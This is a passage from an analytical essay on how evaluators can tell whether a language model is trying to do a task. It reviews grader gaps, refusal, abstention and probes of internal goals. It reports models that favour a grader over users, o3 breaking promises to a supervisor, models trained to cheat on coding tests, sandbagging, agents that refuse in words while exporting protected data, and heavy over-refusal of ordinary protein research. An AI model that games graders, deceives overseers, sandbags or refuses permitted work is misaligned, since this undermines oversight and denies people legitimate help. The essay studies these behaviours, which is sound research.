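grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops − rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops and users prefer them

A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap, one that follows users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero.

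The opposing preferences are essential because a model that learned only that the grader likes comprehensions, and then wrote more of them, might have concluded that users like them too. Something similar happened in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and started writing comprehensions.

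To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every comparison favoured the party the model had learned to please. The grader-pleasing model favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. The method did less well with the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that model's weak training.

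They then studied o3 at four points in a training run meant to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. Its preference for the grader, averaged across 14 sets of coding tasks, grew over the run, while its preferences between the other parties changed much less. The clearest figures come from an honesty test in which the model needs a certain tool to finish a coding task but has to promise a supervisor not to use it. Early in the run, the model broke its promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and 24 percent of the time if those preferences were swapped. Late in the run, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

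Two more models came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group that had trained them in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. The average grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the cheating version, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The experiment supports Harding and Sharadin's idea that one can compare aims by their predictions, even when the aims normally lead to the same output. But Højmark and colleagues had to alter the network, not just the input. Harding and Sharadin count a network with further training as a new model, so the results describe models closely related to the original. They apply to the original only if the training changed the intended beliefs and little else, which Højmark and colleagues assume but did not check broadly. When they find no gap in a new model, they also can't be sure whether the model is indifferent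 to the grader or the training didn't work.

A large grader gap doesn't show that the model wasn't trying to do the task, since a model that writes comprehensions to please a grader is still writing Python. The grader matters to a claim about ability only when pleasing it conflicts with doing the task. That could be true of the model whose sums are always one too high, and the same method could help test this. One copy would learn that the grader rewards wrong sums and users want right ones, and the other would learn the reverse. The error should disappear in one of the copies if it came from wanting to please the grader or users, and remain in both if it came from a faulty method.

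### A model that refuses everything

The third hard case is a model that refuses every query. None of its outputs is directed at adding, so step 4 discards them all. Because the model never makes an attempt, it is trivially true that it succeeds whenever it makes one. Taken literally, the definition implies that this model can add, and can do anything else it always refuses to do.

The problem also affects other models, because the definition requires only one suitable set of background conditions. A developer can instruct almost any chatbot to decline all arithmetic questions. Under that instruction, even a model that is very bad at addition never attempts a sum and gets it wrong, so it too would count as able to add.

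Harding and Sharadin don't discuss this case, but they say that judgements of reliability in step 5 should depend on how many outputs step 4 discarded. They also warn against claims about ability when a model attempts only a narrow range of queries. The natural way to account for this is to require a minimum number of attempts. Three successes in three attempts would not be enough, because at the usual 95 percent confidence level the true success rate could be as low as 37 percent. Thirty successes in thirty attempts would raise that lower limit to about 90 percent. The attempts should also include both easy and hard queries.

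Once a minimum number of attempts is required, the model that always refuses no longer counts as able to add. But step 5 allows only two results, so the model now counts as unable, even though its refusals don't show that it can't add. A third result, "not enough attempts to tell", would be more accurate. For such cases, Harding and Sharadin suggest defining success by what happens inside the model instead of by what it prints.

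### What prompting and fine-tuning change

Separating attempts from successes replaces the single score of an ordinary test with two rates: how often the model attempts the task, and how often it succeeds when it does. Harding and Sharadin use this distinction to describe the effects of different prompts.

In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains several solved examples before the real query. Harding and Sharadin think the examples work partly by getting the model to attempt the intended task instead of another one. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt leads the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They say this changes how likely an attempt is to succeed, not whether the model makes one.

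Suppose a base model, given 100 sums with no other text, attempts 40 and gets 36 right. With solved examples in the prompt, it attempts 90 and gets 81 right. Its overall score rises from 36 to 81 percent, but it gets 90 percent of its attempts right both times, so the examples have made it attempt more sums without making it better at adding. If it then writes out its working and gets 88 of 90 attempts right, it has become better at adding.

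Real prompts are unlikely to divide so neatly. Solved examples can show a method as well as a task, and an instruction to reason step by step also indicates that there is a problem to solve, so an evaluator would have to measure both numbers for each prompt.

Harding and Sharadin make a similar claim about training on people's rankings of responses. They think it mostly changes what a model attempts and leaves its success rate per attempt unchanged. They point out that this training changes the network little compared with the earlier stages, and that the usual methods penalise large departures from the original model's outputs. People can also get around its effects with clever prompts, or undo them with a little more training. These last two points are the strongest, because an ability that had really gone would be hard to recover with so little effort.

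The distinction resembles the one Voudouris and colleagues draw between capabilities and propensities. But they measure how the probability of a behaviour changes as difficulty or incentives change, so nobody has to decide whether each output was an attempt. Their approach does require an evaluator to know in advance which features of a situation make a task harder and which affect the model's inclination to do it. They say that no mature theory of this exists yet for AI.

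Harding and Sharadin raise a difficulty for their own account. They imagine a model whose training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. They think people would want to say that the training had removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried. This is Lehrer's red-sweets objection again. Harding and Sharadin aren't sure that this conditional is definitely true or false, given how little they mean by "trying". If necessary, they would adopt Mandelkern and colleagues' amendment about available actions.

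Harding and Sharadin treat a perfect content filter differently from perfect training. If a filter blocks all hate speech before it reaches the user, the model and filter together can't produce any, but the model on its own keeps the ability. An evaluator could confirm this by reading the model's outputs before they are filtered. A perfectly trained model would produce no hate speech even before filtering, so after a minimum number of attempts, the result under the protocol would be that the model is unable to produce it.

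For a dangerous skill, that result could be badly misleading, since further training might bring the behaviour back. Harding and Sharadin would count the retrained network as a different model, but they accept that if retraining takes little computation, this is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. They also suggest measuring how hard the ability is to elicit by the amount of computation retraining takes.

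## Accepting an instruction instead of refusing it

Harding and Sharadin's test requires an evaluator to compare explanations of what a model printed. A simpler criterion is that a model starts trying to do a task when it accepts the instruction instead of refusing it. A model that answers "What is 23 + 34?" with either "57" or "67" has accepted the instruction, while the shop model's reply is a refusal. Evaluators already sort responses this way, usually by having another language model label them. The criterion suits post-trained models best, since a base model that continues a worksheet has neither accepted nor refused an instruction.

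### How training produces refusals

Developers teach models to refuse in the same two stages of post-training that teach them to be helpful. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI scored GPT-5's responses in the second stage, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. For prompts that raise safety questions, the score was

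reward = helpfulness × safety

where both numbers run from 0 to 1. A detailed answer to a dangerous request might have a safety of 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. A bare "I can't help with that" is perfectly safe, but if its helpfulness is 0.1 it earns only 0.1. A refusal that suggests useful alternatives might earn 0.6.

Earlier OpenAI models such as o3 learned either to comply fully or to refuse. GPT-5 learned three kinds of response: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that gives only general guidance, and a refusal with alternatives. The change may be better for users, but it makes this candidate for trying harder to apply, because a safe-completion accepts part of the request and declines the rest.

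Recent studies lend some support to Harding and Sharadin's view that this kind of training leaves abilities mostly intact. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), changing the refusals in a model's training data made a negligible difference to its scores on six standard tests, but those tests don't cover the tasks the model learned to refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from two small models. When the models answered questions they usually refuse, they were about as accurate as on questions they never refuse.

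### When the choice shows

A chat model that does no reasoning has to choose whether to accept or refuse an instruction by the time it prints its first word, which usually begins either an answer or an apology. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, located this choice in four open models in the formatting at the end of the prompt that marks where the reply should start.

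In reasoning models, whether the model refuses can be determined later, during the reasoning. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four of these models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning, then five final answers from each piece. In all four models, answers that shared a piece of reasoning differed less from one another than answers that did not, which would not happen if the choice came before the reasoning. Among requests where the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning, a small DeepSeek model's outcome was often settled by the end of its first sentence, and two opening sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. The outcome was settled more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

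A model often accepts an instruction before it does most of the work. A chat model that writes a two-page proof has usually accepted the request by the first line, and nearly everything that makes the proof good or bad comes afterwards.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Research since 2025 suggests that a model's judgment that a request is harmful is usually separate, inside the network, from its refusal of the request.

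Researchers look for "directions", which are patterns in the lists of numbers that make up a network's internal activity. They can measure how strongly a direction is present or add more of it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) traced refusal in chat models to one direction. When they added this direction to the models' activity, the models refused harmless instructions.

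That direction could have represented harm, refusal, or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) compared a model's activity at two places in the prompt to distinguish these possibilities. At the last word of the user's instruction, requests clustered by whether they were harmful, and at the end of the prompt, they clustered by whether the model went on to refuse. Zhao and colleagues then asked the model whether harmless instructions could cause harm. Adding the harm direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A model can therefore represent a request as harmless and still refuse it.

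Two studies from 2026 support the separation. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model and found that the signal for harm was clearest in the middle layers, while the changes that produce a refusal grew towards the late layers. The two had almost unrelated directions. Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions for refusal and moral judgment in the open model OLMo-3 and found a similarity of 0.10, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The refusal direction also barely resembled anything in the same model before post-training (0.155), whereas the model's representation of moral content had already formed by then. However, refusal in Llama-3.1 drew on a broad range of moral information, while in OLMo-3 it drew mostly on a narrow signal of harm.

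These results identify something inside the network that the candidate could refer to, at least for safety refusals. The shop model's refusal to do arithmetic could work differently. It is also unclear whether the refusal direction represents declining or only the words models use to decline. When a reader raised this about the experiment with "No" and "Certainly", Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may just elicit refusal words, and called it an interesting question whether models represent the idea of declining at all. If they don't, an evaluator could use the direction to predict what a model is about to print, but not to determine whether it has declined the task.

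### Accepting without attempting, and the reverse

If accepting an instruction were the same as attempting the task, two of the four combinations in this table would never occur.

| | Attempts the task | Does not attempt the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts** | takes a coding job and submits a program | returns a placeholder or an evasive answer |
| **Refuses** | declines in words but carries out the request | declines and does nothing |

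The top left and bottom right are easy to document. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models paid coding jobs, and the models accepted many that they then failed. Plain refusals are just as common. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) recorded them from nearly all of the 19 models it tested with prompts about protein design.

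In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six models they tested as agents sometimes refused a request while carrying it out. One model called tools to query and export protected data while replying that it had to follow data protection protocols. There were 219 such cases even when the instructions told models to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool.

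Some of these cases may be less strange than they look. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the last message in each exchange, so a model could have fetched the records, looked at them and then declined to pass them on. It would have attempted one part of the request and refused the other. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) describes a looser mismatch between words and actions. Qwen3-14B refused 75 percent of harmful requests in chat, but went ahead with 52 percent of those once it had tools. The chat and the tool use were separate occasions, so Qwen may have accepted the second time. Either way, a refusal in words is poor evidence that a model has done nothing.

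A defender of the candidate could say that acceptance depends only on what the model does, so a model that exports the records has accepted the request whatever it says. This removes the awkward combination of a verbal refusal and an attempt, but only by treating the attempt itself as the acceptance.

Accepting an instruction without attempting it is harder to document, because a placeholder can look like a bad attempt. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) provides the nearest case. It tested models with a search tool on questions that had no answer. The models often made one up, and 65 percent of the invented answers were phrases copied from an irrelevant passage returned by the search. Copying a phrase to fill the space is much like handing in a placeholder, but a model could also have copied it because it misread the passage.

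Developers treat it as a real possibility that a model will accept an instruction and then sandbag, giving a worse answer than it could while implying that the answer is its best. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, rules this out. It asks Claude models either to help as well as they can or to make clear where they are falling short.

### "I can't"

"I can't help with that" usually means "I won't" when a model writes it, and many such statements are false if taken literally. The labelling instructions in *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) define a direct refusal as a response in which the model says it "cannot, in the sense of will not" answer.

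The clearest cases are over-refusals, where a model declines a request it should have accepted. The best-known tests of this use harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six current models on several of these tests and found the tests close to saturated, so they no longer distinguish very well between models.

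Over-refusal is still severe in some specialist work. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three research prompts. Each set asked for the same kind of protein design work on an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous microbe, and one with possible military or criminal uses. Given the same prompts, leading models refused outright between 0.1 and 94.6 percent of the time. A third of the prompts concerned ordinary human proteins, so the model with the highest refusal rate must have refused more than 80 percent of those. Differences in protein knowledge are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

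The acceptance candidate gets these cases right. It counts "I can't" as a refusal rather than an attempt, so the response isn't evidence against the model's ability. But sometimes "I can't" is true. When a model with no internet connection says it can't look up today's weather, its statement is good evidence of what it can't do in those conditions. Under this candidate, we would discard that evidence along with the false claims.

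An evaluator who wanted to keep the honest reports of inability would need to know how well models judge their own abilities. Barkan and colleagues asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks, and separately had them try. Every model overestimated its success, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so false claims of inability don't seem to come from a general lack of confidence.

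The paid jobs show how such estimates affect acceptance. Each job paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, so a model with probability p of succeeding could expect to make

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1)

The jobs were chosen so that the model could do about half of them. A model that estimated an 80 percent chance of success would expect to make 60 cents per job, when the true average was zero. The models' choices were sensible given their estimates, but the estimates were too high, so many models took jobs they should have turned down.

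Most models were nevertheless better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't, so when one refused a task, that was weak evidence it would have failed. The candidate doesn't separate these refusals from refusals for safety reasons, which usually aren't evidence of inability.

### "I don't know"

A model abstains when it declines to answer because it isn't sure of the answer. This can look just like a refusal, but it may come at the end of an attempt. Someone who says "I don't know" when asked for a name may have spent a minute trying to remember it and failed, or may have said so immediately, without trying, to avoid the conversation.

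Whether abstaining is a failure depends on the task. In *RefusalBench* (2025), an unrelated test with the same name as the one on proteins, models answer questions from documents that the testers have altered. Every leading model in the study had answered these questions correctly from the original documents. If an alteration leaves a question without a reliable answer, the testers score declining to answer as correct. A rule that counts every refusal as a lack of trying would exclude these correct responses.

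How often a model abstains also depends as much on its training and tools as on what it knows. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, three of the models abstained on an average of 24 percent of unanswerable questions when the search tool returned irrelevant passages, and 84 percent when it refused the query. For two larger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the tool's refusal raised the rate only from 1.4 to 3.2 percent, but an instruction in the prompt raised it to 17 percent. Search-R1, whose training rewarded exact answers and never rewarded "unknown", abstained less than 1 percent of the time.

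For a model with tools, the record of its actions can help show whether it made an attempt. If it ran six searches and then said that it couldn't find the answer, it did. A chat model that replies only "I don't know" leaves no such record, and the acceptance candidate gives no reason either to count that reply as an attempt or to rule it out as one.

### Stopping halfway

An agent can accept a job that takes hundreds of steps and give up after fifty. If accepting the job at the start were enough for trying, the agent would count as trying to do the whole job, and its failure would be evidence against its ability. That seems right if it stopped because it was stuck, but not if it stopped because it found something in the files that made it decide the job was unethical.

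There are few reports of this. Cartagena and Teixeira mention that AgentHarm, an earlier test of harmful tasks for agents, noted refusals that came only after the model had used several tools. It is probably rarer for a model to give up on harmless work because it doubts its ability, since confidence does not reliably fall as the work goes on. When Barkan and colleagues asked models for a new estimate after each step of long software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed.

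The natural repair is to ask at every step whether the model still accepts the instruction, but this leads back to Harding and Sharadin's candidate. After the first step there is usually no new instruction to accept, so the only sign that the model still accepts the original one is that its actions are still aimed at the job.

### Whether acceptance is only the start of trying

Long tasks suggest that accepting an instruction differs from trying to follow it, roughly as agreeing to do something differs from doing it. Someone can sincerely promise to paint your house on Saturday and then never start. A model that replies only "Sure, I'll add those up" has likewise agreed to do the sum, but nobody would call that much of an attempt.

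The best reply concerns answers that take a single step. If a model's whole response to "What is 23 + 34?" is "57", it accepted the instruction and carried it out in the same step. Asking what it did besides accept is like asking what a person did besides answer when they said "four" to "What is two plus two?" For tasks like this, the model may have done nothing besides accept.

A model that replies "50" to every sum accepts the instruction each time by any ordinary standard, because it never declines and always gives a number. Yet it fails the first part of Harding and Sharadin's test, because its answer never changes with the numbers in the sum. Accepting an instruction is therefore different from attempting it, even though both can happen at the same instant. An evaluator can only tell them apart here by looking at several replies or inside the network.

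### Spotting acceptance without grading the answer

Acceptance easily meets two of the five requirements for a substitute for trying. A model can accept a task and still fail at it, as with "67". Acceptance can also vary within the same model, sometimes even for the same prompt, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found.

Acceptance is less useful for identifying which task the model took up. If the model prints 57 because the prompt dictates that output, it has accepted an instruction, but not an instruction to add. The evaluator still has to work out which instruction the model accepted.

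A refusal also doesn't always come from the network being tested. Weidener and colleagues found that prompts sent through Anthropic's service were refused far more often than prompts sent to other providers. Of those refusals, 99.8 percent cited safety policy, which the researchers took as a sign of a small set of standard templates. They attribute the difference more to the service around the model than to the model's weights. If a filter sends the refusal, the network hasn't declined anything, and a tester who sees only the final reply may not be able to tell which of them refused.

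Acceptance is an attractive candidate mainly because evaluators seem able to detect it without knowing whether the model can do the task. Early studies searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which would misclassify "I'm sorry for the confusion, the answer is 57" as a refusal. Current studies mostly use a language model as judge and tell it to ignore the quality of the reply. *Who Pays More for Safety?* counts any direct attempt at a response as a direct answer, "regardless of how accurate or relevant the response is". These labels can be fairly reliable. Jordan had two judge models sort replies into complied, partial, refused and clarify. Where the judges agreed, a person labelling the replies independently gave the same label 91 percent of the time.

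Many replies neither fully refuse nor fully accept an instruction. Weidener and colleagues found that half of the leading models they compared tended to hedge but help when given protein prompts with possible harmful uses. The judge in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) scores replies from 0 for a complete refusal to 100 for a direct answer, with 50 for a reply that hedges heavily or answers only indirectly. A scale describes such replies better than a yes-or-no label, but someone still has to decide how much acceptance counts as an attempt.

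A more serious problem is that these judges can ignore quality only because they don't ask whether the model attempted the task. A judge told to disregard accuracy and relevance will pass a model that answers "50" to everything, along with any placeholder that looks like an answer. To exclude such replies, the judge has to decide whether the model seriously tried to work out the sum. A single wrong number isn't enough to tell, and if the judge relies on the quality of the answer instead, it can't distinguish a model that is bad at adding from one that never tried.

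## A goal represented inside the network

The difference between a model that is bad at adding and one that never tried may be visible inside the network. On the third candidate, a model tries to add when an internal state represents adding as the task and drives what the model prints. An internal state is a pattern in the network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

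### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers can look for such states by training a probe, a small program like those that read the Othello board from a model's activations. A researcher could write a few thousand prompts, half asking for the sum of two numbers and half for the product, and record each prompt's activations at one layer and one token. The researcher would then train the probe to identify the task from these activations and test it on new prompts. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the task, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely correlates with the task, such as the word "times".

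The other way is to change the activations and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, the researcher replaces some activations from one run with those from another. For example, the researcher could run "Add 12 and 5", save the last token's activations in one layer, and write them over the corresponding activations while the model processes "Multiply 23 and 34".

- If the model still prints 782, the saved state made no difference.
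- If it prints 17, the saved state contained the answer to the first sum.
- If it prints 57, the saved state carried the task of adding, and the network applied it to the new numbers.

In a variant called steering, the researcher adds a pattern to the activations instead of replacing them. Arditi and colleagues used steering with the refusal direction.

### Task vectors and function vectors

Hendel and colleagues obtained similar results in 2023, using a method that Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe and repeat in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. The first prompt gives several countries with their capitals, then a new country and a colon. The researcher saves the activations at that last colon, usually from a middle layer, and copies them into a second prompt that contains only a different country. The model then tends to name that country's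 capital, although the second prompt contains no request for it. Hendel and colleagues called the saved activations a task vector.

Todd and colleagues found a similar pattern, the function vector, at about the same time. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, set out the procedure:

1. Collect prompts with solved examples that the model answers correctly. For each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), average its output over these prompts.
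2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that Japan might come with Santiago. The prompt no longer shows what the task is.
3. Put one head's average output into the shuffled prompt and measure the effect:

   effect of a head = probability of the right answer with the replacement − probability without it

4. Add up the average outputs of the 20 heads with the largest effects. The sum is the function vector, which the researcher adds to the activations for a new prompt.

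Davidson and colleagues applied this procedure to written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". Adding the resulting vectors to prompts with no instruction or examples raised accuracy from below 20 percent to above 50 percent in the best models. But instructions and examples worked largely through different parts of the network. Of the 20 most important heads for each, the two shared only seven in Llama models with three billion weights and four in those with eight billion. There may therefore be no single state that represents finding capitals. Task vectors also still lack a rigorous definition, according to *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026).

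Li and colleagues found that a model's activations can represent a task without being able to make the model perform it. In Google's Gemma 3 models, a probe could identify the task from activations at tokens throughout the prompt. But copying activations into a new prompt restored the task only when they came from certain tokens, chiefly the colon just before an answer. They call the more widespread representation "inert". On two counting tasks, even the colon's activations recovered less than half of the accuracy that examples in the prompt gave.

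In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) found that when a task is given as a written instruction, the state representing it forms at the end of the instruction, before the model has read the query. Probes could tell the states for different tasks apart more than 98 percent of the time, in both base and post-trained models. Bigoulaeva and colleagues then traced how information flowed from this state to the answer in small OLMo-2 models. The early layers processed different instructions in nearly the same way, while the later layers used different heads for different tasks. They conclude that the states act as "circuit selectors", which determine what parts of the network handle the query, and that the states gain this role only through instruction training. If so, a base model can represent an instruction without that representation determining how the network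 handles the query.

### Whether a model registers that it is following an instruction

A task vector is specific to one task. If a model had a general signal that it was following an instruction, one probe could detect attempts at any task. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, trained probes to predict whether a model's response would comply with its instructions. The probes worked on new tasks but performed close to chance on new types of instruction.

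In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) looked in three small models for a general signal across nine tasks, such as writing exactly four words or writing a positive review. A probe trained on all nine tasks did worse than the best probes for single tasks, and probes for one task often failed on others. Accuracy was near chance until the response began, then rose to between 85 and 95 percent. Rocchetti and Ferrara infer that models monitor their compliance as they write instead of planning it in advance. But their design may have guaranteed the near-chance accuracy before the response, because they took activations from a fixed set of responses collected beforehand. If the same prompt comes before both a good and a bad response, the activations before the response are identical, so no probe could use them to predict which response follows.

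Even a perfect signal of this kind would not identify trying, because it tracks success. A model that aims for four words and writes five has still tried, but the probe would classify its attempt as a failure. A signal that predicts success also does not necessarily help produce it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that none of seven ways of steering along directions associated with correct answers gave a consistent improvement.

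### Planning a rhyme

Some internal states represent what a model will write several words later. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" representation, the model wrote something else.

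*What's the plan?* (2026) divides this process into forward planning, which is forming a representation of the rhyme in advance, and backward planning, which is using that representation to choose the words that lead up to the rhyme. It reports evidence of planning in 23 open models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), changing the representation of the rhyme also changed the words before the rhyme. In models with 8 and 14 billion weights, the change was greater than random sampling would cause, but in two much smaller models it was not.

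Probes can detect a planned rhyme at a position where it has little effect on the model's output. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probes to read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in large models from three families. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. It almost never switched in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which kept using the information stored at the last word of the first line.

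Backward planning is the best evidence so far that some of these states resemble goals. A state that makes a model say "Cairo" after "Egypt" produces its result in one step, whereas the state for "rabbit" influences a series of different words so that the line can end with "rabbit". But ending a line with that word is only a small part of writing a couplet.

### GPT-OSS-20B in grid worlds

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a goal that lasts over many actions. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a square grid with walls, with its own position marked A and a goal marked G. The model had to reach G in as few steps as possible. At each step, it saw the whole map, reasoned briefly, and chose to move up, down, left or right.

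The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares across and from open floors to mazes. On average, the model made optimal moves about 97 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 percent on the largest. Arghal and colleagues then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along a diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance, so the model was not relying on a habit such as moving right. Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test uses the same kind of evidence.

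For each square on the map, a probe predicted from the activations whether it held the model, the goal, a wall or nothing. On grids 11 squares across, a simple linear probe was only 39 percent accurate, while a small neural network reached about 76 percent. The decoded maps often marked several squares around the true goal as the goal, but the best guess was on average less than two steps from it. After the model had reasoned, overall accuracy fell from 75 to 60 percent.

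Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so it could not infer later moves from its guesses about earlier ones. It got the next move right 41.5 percent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 percent after, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Before reasoning, it got all five of the next moves right 7.3 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for random guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, it did worse after reasoning than before. Reasoning seems to replace some of the information about the map and the longer route with information about the next step.

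Arghal and colleagues also found that, on average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They take this to mean that many errors came from a poor picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but some of the decoded map's inaccuracy probably comes from the probe. The model's moves fitted the decoded map less often than they fitted the real grid (82.5 against about 87 percent), which is odd if the model was acting on the decoded map.

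The evidence that these states drive the moves is weaker. Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from grids where the model or the goal was somewhere else, so that a different move was best. Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers together did, but only at the grid's tokens or the token just before the move. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so that result is little help in locating a goal. The single-layer result doesn't rule out a goal either. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that patching two layers together could have a larger effect than the two separate effects combined, so patching one layer at a time could miss a goal spread over several.

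Representing the goal square is also different from having the goal of reaching it, because a model told to stay away from G would still need to represent G's location. The probe for upcoming moves comes closer to what the candidate requires, but it doesn't show why the model is about to make those moves.

### The useless key

Some grids contained a key and a locked door on the way to the goal. The model collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were towards it. In a third version, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 percent of those runs.

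This could mean that the model had a second goal of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the task in the prompt did not always suppress the association. Another possible explanation is the prompt itself, in which they described how keys open doors and told the model to fetch the key first if a door blocked its path. A model that applied this rule carelessly would pick up useless keys as a mistaken means to its assigned goal.

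The key also had only a weak effect on the model's moves. With no door, 97 percent of all moves were optimal and the model reached the goal in 99 percent of runs, so moves that wasted time on the key made up only about 2 percent of the total. Some of those may have been ordinary errors that happened to go toward the key, because on an open grid two of the four possible moves usually bring the model closer to any given square.

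Distraction therefore seems more likely than a second goal, though the experiment doesn't settle it. If the model had a second goal of collecting keys, it should make longer detours for them and keep doing so after the prompt is changed to describe them as useless, whereas if it was misapplying the rule, it should stop once the rule is removed. The probes can't distinguish between these explanations because they had no category for keys.

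### The objection from decodability

Suppose a probe finds "addition" in a model's activations after the prompt "What is 23 + 34?" The main objection to taking this as a sign of trying runs as follows:

1. The prompt states the task.
2. A network that processes a prompt will usually carry information about what the prompt states.
3. So a probe can usually identify the task from the activations, whether or not the model pursues it.
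4. If a sign appears whether or not the model pursues a task, it doesn't show that the model is pursuing it.
5. So being able to decode a task from a model's activations doesn't show that the model is trying to do it.

The inert representations in Gemma, the unused rhymes at the line break and the instruction states in base models all support the second premise, though it isn't necessarily true, since a network could discard what it doesn't need. *DeRail* (2026) gives an example from robotics, a system that turns images and instructions into movements. Differences between instructions remained clear throughout the language part of the network, but as the gripper approached an object, they became much weaker in the part that generates movement.

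The argument succeeds against probes used alone, including those that read positions and plans in the grid worlds. Someone could deny the fourth premise by saying that a network with only inert information about a task is trying weakly, but then nearly every model would be trying to do everything its prompts mention, including the sum that the shop model refuses to do.

### What intervention adds

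A state that is only a trace of the prompt would not qualify, because this candidate requires the state to drive the output as well as represent the task. Researchers can test this directly by intervening on the state. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024), models received requests with no instruction about format, and about 10 percent of their answers matched the intended format by chance. Adding the vector for the missing instruction to the models' activations raised this to about 30 percent. The prompt did not state the instruction, so a trace of the prompt can't explain the increase.

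Steering results need controls, though. *Who is In Charge?* gave models conflicting instructions and steered them with a vector meant to make them follow the one with more authority. The vector strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed to favour, and random vectors increased compliance too. A change in behaviour after steering is therefore weak evidence that the vector represented the task, unless random vectors fail to produce the same change.

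A state that passes these tests may still be only a trigger. Pressing a button on a jukebox selects a record and causes it to play, but the jukebox doesn't have the goal of playing that record. The term "circuit selector" suggests a similar kind of trigger. We would have more reason to call a state a goal if it led to different steps in different circumstances, and to a new route when the first was blocked. Backward planning shows a little of this flexibility. The behaviour in the grid worlds shows more, but the researchers have not found a state that produces it.

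This may not matter for a claim about adding two-digit numbers. The conditional analysis requires something that plays the role of trying, and a trigger could do that if it is present when the model answers "67" and absent when the model continues a worksheet. This matters more for long tasks, because a trigger at the start, like acceptance, doesn't show that the model is still pursuing the task later.

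### A refused task that is still represented

When the shop model refuses to add 23 and 34, its activations probably still carry the information that the user asked for a sum, and they may even contain the answer. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) told models to withhold the answer to a question with two options. A probe could still read the correct option from the activations of a model that never gave it. Such a result is evidence about the model's ability, but it isn't evidence that the model tried to give the answer.

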